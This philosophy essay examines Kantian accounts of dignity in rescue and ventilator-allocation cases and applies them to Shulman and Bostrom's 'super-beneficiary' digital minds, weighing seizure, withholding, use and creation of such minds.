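The argument does not require us to let someone die to prevent a million headaches. Zhang holds that a headache gives us no reason at all when a life is at stake, just as the chance to improve a stamp collection gives a collector no reason to hasten his rich uncle's death. A Kantian can welcome this, because it explains why we should not let a person die for the sake of comfort, however many people would enjoy it.

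Muñoz points out that Zhang assumes two deaths are worse than one, which Taurek denies. A Kantian can accept this assumption and still reject another step in Zhang's argument. If the reason to save Ann does not become weaker as more people die elsewhere, as No Defeat suggests, then the reason to save Ben does not become stronger when saving him leaves fewer people to die.

### Ventilators and intensive care beds

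Kerstein applies these ideas to hospitals short of ventilators or intensive care beds. He attributes the orthodox view, that persons have incomparable worth, to Hill, Velleman and Wood, and argues that it is too restrictive. For example, a ventilator might give a 13-year-old decades of life but a 60-year-old only a few years. He thinks the orthodox view forbids giving it directly to the child, because this would imply that she is worth more. The view would presumably require a lottery instead. He adds that we would also violate people's dignity if we saved 50,000 people straightaway instead of five on the grounds that the larger group had more worth.

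Kerstein himself holds that persons have preeminent worth, which allows such comparisons. One way to respect this worth is to preserve persons for as long as possible, as we might preserve a great painting. On this view, the hospital may either treat the 13-year-old straightaway or hold a lottery.

Kerstein compares this with a framework that the University of Pittsburgh developed during the COVID-19 pandemic, which gives patients points and treats those with the lowest scores first. Abby and Bethany are both seven and equally likely to survive their hospital stay. Abby has an expected lifespan of 80 years, and Bethany, who has another illness, has one of 60. The framework gives each girl one point but subtracts a point from Bethany's score because she lives in a highly disadvantaged neighborhood, so Bethany gets the ventilator. Kerstein thinks this fails to respect Abby's dignity, since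 neither girl's worth depends on where she lives. In his view, the hospital may choose Abby or hold a lottery.

The same reasoning has a harsher result for two 60-year-olds, Cindy and Danny. With treatment, Cindy would live another 10 years and Danny another 20. The difference is partly due to Danny, who blocked health clinics in Cindy's neighborhood to further a land deal. On Kerstein's view, the hospital may treat Danny straightaway, but treating Cindy straightaway would fail to respect Danny's dignity. Kerstein admits that some people will count this against his view.

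His criticism of the orthodox view is less damaging than it looks. On that view, greater worth cannot be a reason to save the 50,000, but there may be other reasons, and Tenenbaum and Zhang each offer a different one. Kerstein's alternative also has a problem. If what matters is how many years persons continue to exist, saving one child with 70 years ahead of her would take priority over saving three adults with 20 years each.

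### What the readings permit

Wood holds that we may not trade one bearer of dignity for others, so he cannot argue that the rescuer should save the five because they are worth more. But driving to the five is not such a trade, since she does not use the one person or take anything from him. Saving the larger group would pass Wood's test of respect and reasonable consent if she would have done the same whoever was in it. Tossing a coin might pass too. Nothing in his account of worth makes saving the five a duty, though he could accept Tenenbaum's argument that it is.

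Hill's theory supports a duty to save the five more directly. His legislators can consider each person's interest in staying alive without adding up anyone's worth. If nobody knows which of the six she will be, her chance of survival is about 83 percent under a rule of saving the five, 72 percent under Timmermann's lottery and 50 percent under a coin toss. Unlike the transplant rule, a rule of saving the five does not make anyone's body available to strangers, so the legislators have good reason to adopt it, perhaps with an exception for rescuers whose own children are in danger.

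On Sensen's reading, dignity does not justify any duty, so the rescuer has to ask what the categorical imperative requires. It forbids her to drive past both accidents out of indifference. But saving the larger group and going to the nearest person are both principles that everyone could adopt. Unless a Kantian finds some other fault with the second principle, the rescuer may act on either.

On Waldron's view, all six people have the same high rank, so the rescuer may not save the one because he is a duke or a famous surgeon, as she might have done when only a few people had high rank. But equal rank does not determine whether she should save the greater number. Peers who vote have equal standing whether a majority decides or each of them has a veto, so a rescuer can treat the six as equals in rank whether she saves the five or tosses a coin.

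## Digital minds that gain more welfare from resources than people do

Everyone in the rescue case stands to lose the same thing, a human life, but in the allocation case one party could gain far more from the same resources than any human could. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call such a being a super-beneficiary and argue that advanced technology could produce many of them as conscious minds running on computers.

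The idea comes from Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. Nozick used it against utilitarianism, which seems to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Parfit found it hard to imagine one life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life, but he thought a large enough population could have a similar effect. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could surpass us both in welfare per life and in number.

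### How a mind could gain so much

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds could gain more welfare from resources than people do. Some make a good life cheaper, because a digital mind needs no food or housing, does not age, and can enjoy virtual goods that cost less than physical ones. On fast hardware, it might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

Other routes make the life itself better. Engineers could leave out the boredom and tolerance that wear down human pleasures. Digital pleasures might also be more intense than ours, because evolutionary pressure was stronger for terrible pains than for equally strong pleasures. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a digital mind could have wants that are trivially easy to satisfy,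 such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Its wants might also be stronger than ours, though it is hard to compare the strength of wants across minds. If well-being includes knowledge, friendship and achievement, a digital mind could have more of these too. There is also no obvious reason why minds of our size should produce well-being most efficiently. Copying, the remaining route, could make digital minds very numerous.

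*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts how much digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from minds with over 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. Many doubted that anyone could build such minds so soon, and some questioned whether the figure of 1,000 means anything.

The survey question was about capacity, whereas Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries by how efficiently they turn resources into welfare. An efficient mind with a human-sized capacity would not threaten anyone on its own, because a tiny amount of the resource would satisfy it completely. A single mind can make an enormous claim on resources only if it keeps benefiting as it receives more.

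Shulman and Bostrom also discuss *super-patients*, beings with a higher moral status than ours. The philosopher Shelly Kagan holds that the same interest counts for more when it belongs to a being of higher status. On such a view, a super-patient's headache might count as much as ten of ours even if it hurt no more. A super-beneficiary does not need higher status, since its claim comes from how much it gains.

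### One large claim and many small ones

Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects to counting copying as a way for digital minds to become super-beneficiaries. Digital minds could outnumber us without any of them gaining more from a unit of resources than a human does. A thousand minds that would each gain 10 units of well-being have the same total at stake as one mind that would gain 10,000, but only the single mind is a super-beneficiary.

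The difference matters because several arguments against adding up welfare apply only to the thousand minds. Korsgaard asks for whom a total would be good, and Taurek asks for whom several deaths would be worse than one. No single mind among the thousand enjoys their combined welfare, but the super-beneficiary enjoys all 10,000 units itself.

Comparing individuals one at a time does not protect people either. On Portmore's test, a person can reasonably refuse to be used as a means only if she has at least as much at stake as any other individual. If we measure stakes in welfare, a super-beneficiary could have more at stake than her whole life is worth to her, and she could no longer reasonably refuse. A Kantian who wants to protect her therefore has to deny that her life is a quantity of welfare, and can appeal to the distinction between price and dignity to do so.

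### A hundred units and four demands

Suppose 100 units of a resource are available. A person needs 10 of them to live, and gains 1 unit of well-being from each one she receives. A digital mind gains 1,000 units of well-being from each, and will survive and be content even if it receives nothing.

| Units to the person | Units to the mind | What happens to the person | Total gain in well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
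| 0 | 100 | She dies | 100,000 |
| 10 | 90 | She lives | 90,010 |
| 50 | 50 | She lives in more comfort | 50,050 |

Someone who maximizes welfare would let her die, because saving her would mean 9,990 fewer units of well-being. Shulman and Bostrom likewise conclude that, under a simple form of utilitarianism, we ought to transfer everything to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful.

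Strict priority for persons favors the second row, since (0, 90,010) is better than (−1, 100,000). But this result depends on a sharp line between what she needs to live and what merely makes her comfortable. If an eleventh unit would reduce her risk of death by one in a million, she must get that one too under strict priority. The same applies to the twelfth, and so on, so the mind might end up with nothing.

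Shulman and Bostrom note that deontological theories, which restrict how we may pursue good results, often do not require us to give away what we own and forbid us to redistribute what others own. Yet they think most reasonable views are vulnerable to some degree. Even if nobody violates a right, super-beneficiaries might have stronger claims to state aid or natural resources, which would leave less for humans. To see how far dignity answers this, we need to separate four demands that someone might make on the mind's behalf:

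- *Seizure*: the person owns 10 of the units, and the agent must take them from her.
- *Withholding*: nobody owns the 100 units, and the agent must give them all to the mind and none to the person.
- *Use*: the agent must force the person to work for the mind, or kill her for its benefit.
- *Creation*: the mind does not exist yet, and the agent must create it.

### How the readings answer

The table applies each reading to the four demands, assuming that only the mind's welfare is at stake, not its life. The verdicts are all inferences from what each reading's author says about human cases. An asterisk marks verdicts that directly apply a principle the author states, while the others need further premises.

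| Reading | Seizure | Withholding | Use | Creation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse* | No duty* |
| Cummiskey | Refuse* | Refuse* | Refuse* | No duty* |
| Hill | Refuse | Refuse* | Refuse* | No duty |
| Sensen | Refuse, but not because of dignity | Refuse, but not because of dignity | Refuse, but not because of dignity | Dignity gives no answer |
| Bader | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse* | No duty* |
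| Waldron | Refuse if her rank includes a right to what she needs | No verdict | Refuse* | No verdict |
| Rosen | Refuse if the seizure is degrading | No verdict | Refuse | No verdict |

The interpreters agree most about using people to benefit the mind. This is the exchange case with the mind's bliss in place of money or comfort, so Wood, Hill, Waldron and Bader would reject the exchange for the same reasons as before, however large the gain. Cummiskey would reject it too, because bliss is a form of happiness, which he ranks below life and liberty. Sensen again has to rely on the moral law rather than on dignity, and Rosen could call forced service degrading.

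*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) supports the idea that dignity is best suited to this demand. It defines dignity as a weighty form of respect that we owe to someone whom a community has given the status of a person. Appealing to dignity is a way to end a debate by insisting that a "mere means" justification is inadmissible. This rules out enslaving anyone for the mind's sake, but it doesn't determine how the agent should divide 100 units that nobody owns.

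Taking the last 10 units from someone who needs them to live is close to killing her, so anyone who refuses to kill for welfare has a strong reason to refuse this too. That reason doesn't apply if she owns 50 units and the agent takes 40, because she will still live, though less comfortably. She loses 40 units of well-being and the mind gains 40,000. Her loss is tiny by comparison, so on Cummiskey's demanding view of beneficence she ought to hand over the 40 units if the mind is a rational being. Since he also treats beneficence as enforceable, it is hard to see why the state could not take them.

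The other readings do not clearly forbid transferring the 40 units to the digital mind. The units and the comfort they buy both have a price, so the transfer does not trade a person for anything. The Countess of Rutland's rank protected her from arrest, but it did not protect her land from her creditor. Kant's innate right to freedom (6:237) likewise protects a person's body but does not settle who owns which things. Someone who opposes the transfer therefore needs a theory of property, which an account of dignity does not provide.

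The case against withholding help from the person depends on the duty to help people in need. Hill's strict duty to help people in distress covers the person, who will die without help, but not the mind, which is content. Bader also restricts beneficence to people in need. Wood could argue that leaving the person to die to give the mind extra bliss would express contempt for her worth, though he would want to know more about how the agent decided. Sensen can derive a duty to help her from the categorical imperative. Waldron and Rosen would need a further principle, since an agent can give her nothing without denying her rank or humiliating her.

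Cummiskey would give the remaining 90 units to the mind if it is rational, but none of the other authors has a principle that clearly settles where they go. Kant's general duty of beneficence leaves latitude, so the agent may give them to the mind because it will gain more, or divide them in some other way.

### Whether to create such minds

Shulman and Bostrom think that, on views that count creating happy lives as good, populating the future with super-beneficiaries will be very attractive. They also discuss the philosopher Nicholas Agar's argument that we have reason not to create beings whose claims could later oblige us to give up our resources. One could defend this by saying that morality concerns only people who already exist, but this would imply that we have no reason to protect future generations from climate change.

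Mathers replies that future people can matter even if creating happy people is not good. This is the natural position for a Kantian. An end in itself is not something to produce, so the dignity a mind would have is no reason to create it. If the mind will exist anyway, its dignity can still limit what we do now.

Kant's remarks about parents suggest a reason for caution about creating such minds. He says that parents bring a child into the world without its consent, and so are obliged to make it content with its condition as far as they can (6:280–281). If a digital mind would have dignity, its makers would presumably owe it the same, so they should not create a mind that could be content only with resources that other people need to live. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) similarly propose that we should prefer to create minds whose preferences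 do not strongly conflict with those of the existing population.

It may be unclear whether a digital mind has dignity. Schwitzgebel argues in *Humanlike* that we should minimize the creation of systems about whose moral standing people can reasonably and radically disagree. A Kantian has a particular reason to agree, because wrongly denying a system dignity could mean enslaving a person, and wrongly granting it could mean letting a person die for the sake of a thing.

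### Resources that nobody owns

If dignity protects people better against seizure and use than against withholding, its protection depends partly on how much of the world's wealth already has owners. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the overwhelming majority of future resources, even within the solar system, are in outer space, where existing property arrangements do not offer a stable framework. Dignity would then do least to settle how most future resources are distributed.

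Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans get 0.01 percent. A utilitarian would consider this almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it at least 90 percent as good as having everything themselves, because an economy of digital minds would be astronomically rich. Mathers finds it unclear how Shulman and Bostrom reach 90 percent, and guesses they assume that extra wealth matters less to people who already have a great deal.

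With only 100 units, the person would die under the compromise, because her share would be 0.01 of a unit. She would get the 10 units she needs only if there were at least 100,000 in total. A Kantian could therefore accept the percentages in a rich world, but would have to guarantee each person's needs before dividing the rest. Bostrom and Shulman's later paper comes closer to this by proposing that everybody should get access to at least a "fantastically good life". It also tentatively suggests larger minimums, such as a tenth of all accessible natural resources and wealth for existing humanity. Kant's distinction supports a minimum, but it gives no reason to choose a tenth rather than a hundredth.

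### If the digital minds have dignity too

For Kant, a digital mind that could give itself the moral law and act on it would have the same dignity as we do. In the *Groundwork*'s terms, it would be a lawgiving member of the kingdom of ends. Its capacity for pleasure would not give it more dignity.

*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) defends a similar view, based on John Rawls's political philosophy. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that a being is a person if it has two moral powers: a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good. They do not think current AI systems have these powers, but they argue that a future system could have them without feeling anything.

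Rawls compared such powers to the property of lying inside a circle. All points inside a circle are equally inside it, however close they are to the center. So a mind that is better at moral reasoning is not more of a person. On Rawls's view, the weight of a citizen's claim also does not depend on how intensely she wants something. If one citizen wants a nature reserve and another wants a golf course, the state should not decide between them by comparing the strength of their desires. A mind with no welfare and a mind with 1,000 times ours would therefore both be our equals if they had these powers.

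This is a good answer to the case of the super-beneficiary, and it also gives a Kantian a reason to reject super-patients. Kagan could ask why there should be only one circle, since a mind might have powers that we lack entirely. Kant would answer that dignity depends on giving oneself the moral law, which we can already do. Waldron's account is more vulnerable to this objection, because the idea of rank doesn't imply that ours is the highest.

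But equal standing does not protect people from being outnumbered. Suppose 100 units of resources must support one person who needs 10 units to live and 90 digital minds that need 1 unit each. Shulman and Bostrom worry that an equal basic income could fall below what a human needs. In this example, everyone would get about 1.1 units and the person would die. Mathers answers that equal treatment does not require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates against everyone else. If the 100 units are divided according to need, they are exactly enough for all 91 recipients.

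Now suppose there are 100 minds. Together with the person they need 110 units, so either she dies or ten minds do. This is the rescue case again. If Hill's legislators did not know which of the 101 they would be, each would have about a 99 percent chance of surviving under a rule that sacrifices the human and about a 90 percent chance under one that sacrifices ten minds. The argument for driving to the five accident victims would then support saving the minds. Tenenbaum's argument seems to support the same choice if all the parties are strangers to the agent. Cummiskey would go further and let the agent kill the person if that were the only way to save the ten.

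One reply is that the minds may be able to wait. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that US law could recognize AI systems as persons with a right to continued existence and still require an off-switch. Suspending a system while storing its weights and state is reversible, so they compare it to quarantine or detention before trial rather than to killing. Their concern is safety, but the point also applies to scarcity. The 100 minds could share 90 units by taking turns, each running nine-tenths of the time. The person cannot stop eating for a tenth of the year and then resume, so she should get her 10 units. This seems fair with 100 minds, but 9,000 minds would each run only 1 percent of the time, and they might reasonably ask why she never has to give anything up.

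The other reply is to limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. We would surely restrict reproduction then, for example by requiring parents to post a bond that covers their children's needs, so similar rules for digital minds need not be discriminatory. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that someone who duplicates himself might have to share his voting power with the copies. This works for votes but not for survival, because once a copy exists and has dignity, an agent cannot treat it as a hundredth of a person on the grounds that someone made too many. Any restriction that protects survival therefore has to apply before the copies are made.

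Copying also raises the question of who the persons are. In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) describes "fission-fusion monsters", which can divide and merge at will. He presents them as a problem for theories of individual rights, just as utility monsters are a problem for theories that maximize welfare. If a mind splits into 1,000 just before a distribution and merges again afterwards, it is unclear whether 1,000 persons had claims or only one.

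Exact copies also test Kant's statement that what has dignity "admits of no equivalent". Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to delete obsolete minds and immediately replace them with newer ones. If the replacement were an exact copy, it would be a perfect equivalent for anyone who wanted the mind for its work. A Kantian can answer that this is what it means for the mind's *work* to have a price. If the copy is a second person, its existence does not compensate the first for being deleted. But if both are the same person in two places, deleting one may not kill anyone, and the idea of dignity does not settle which description is right.

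### If they lack dignity

A mind might instead feel intense pleasure and pain but have no capacity for morality. On Kant's view it would then have only a price, and the person could simply answer its claims by saying that no amount of something with a price can be an equivalent for her.

This answer may prove too much. Bader accepts that we may ignore the desires of nonrational animals, and the same would apply to this mind. If an engineer could spare it a year of agony by pressing a key, the engineer would, on Bader's account, owe it nothing. The reason we need not die for the mind's bliss is then also a reason we need not make even a slight effort to stop its torment, even if that torment is far worse than any human has suffered.

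Kant's argument that cruelty to animals dulls our sympathy gives little reason to treat digital minds well. A kicked dog yelps, but a digital mind might suffer without showing any sign we recognize. Bostrom and Shulman mention a flexibly intelligent "spreadsheet agent" that could share important features with a sentient animal but have no appealing face or body. An engineer who left such an agent in pain might not become any less kind to other people.

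The obvious repair, giving the mind's welfare direct weight but ranking it below every person's life, solves the super-beneficiary problem only where lives are at stake. The person gets her 10 units, but in every later choice between her comfort and the mind's pleasure, the mind's gain is 1,000 times hers. Anyone who maximizes welfare in those choices would have to give the mind everything beyond what people need to live.

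A better repair is to treat suffering differently from extra happiness. Hill's stricter duty covers only distress, and Korsgaard's argument about animals gives a reason to extend it to beings without dignity. The engineer would then have to press the key, but nobody would have to give up a comfortable life to make a contented mind ecstatic. Mathers makes a similar distinction. He guesses that even a demanding contractualism would not require us to give super-beneficiaries most of what we have, because they would probably not face death or significant suffering without it.

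The hard case is a mind that does face such suffering. Suppose 10 unowned units could either keep the person alive or spare the mind agony 1,000 times worse than any the person could feel. Bader can still give the person the units, because he excludes the mind from the start. Someone who accepts Korsgaard's revision cannot dismiss the agony in that way, and cannot avoid the problem by refusing to add up welfare across beings, since a single being would feel all of it. They can still refuse to kill the person or take the person's property, because those limits do not depend on how much someone else would gain. But they need a further argument to show that the person has the better claim to the 10 units.
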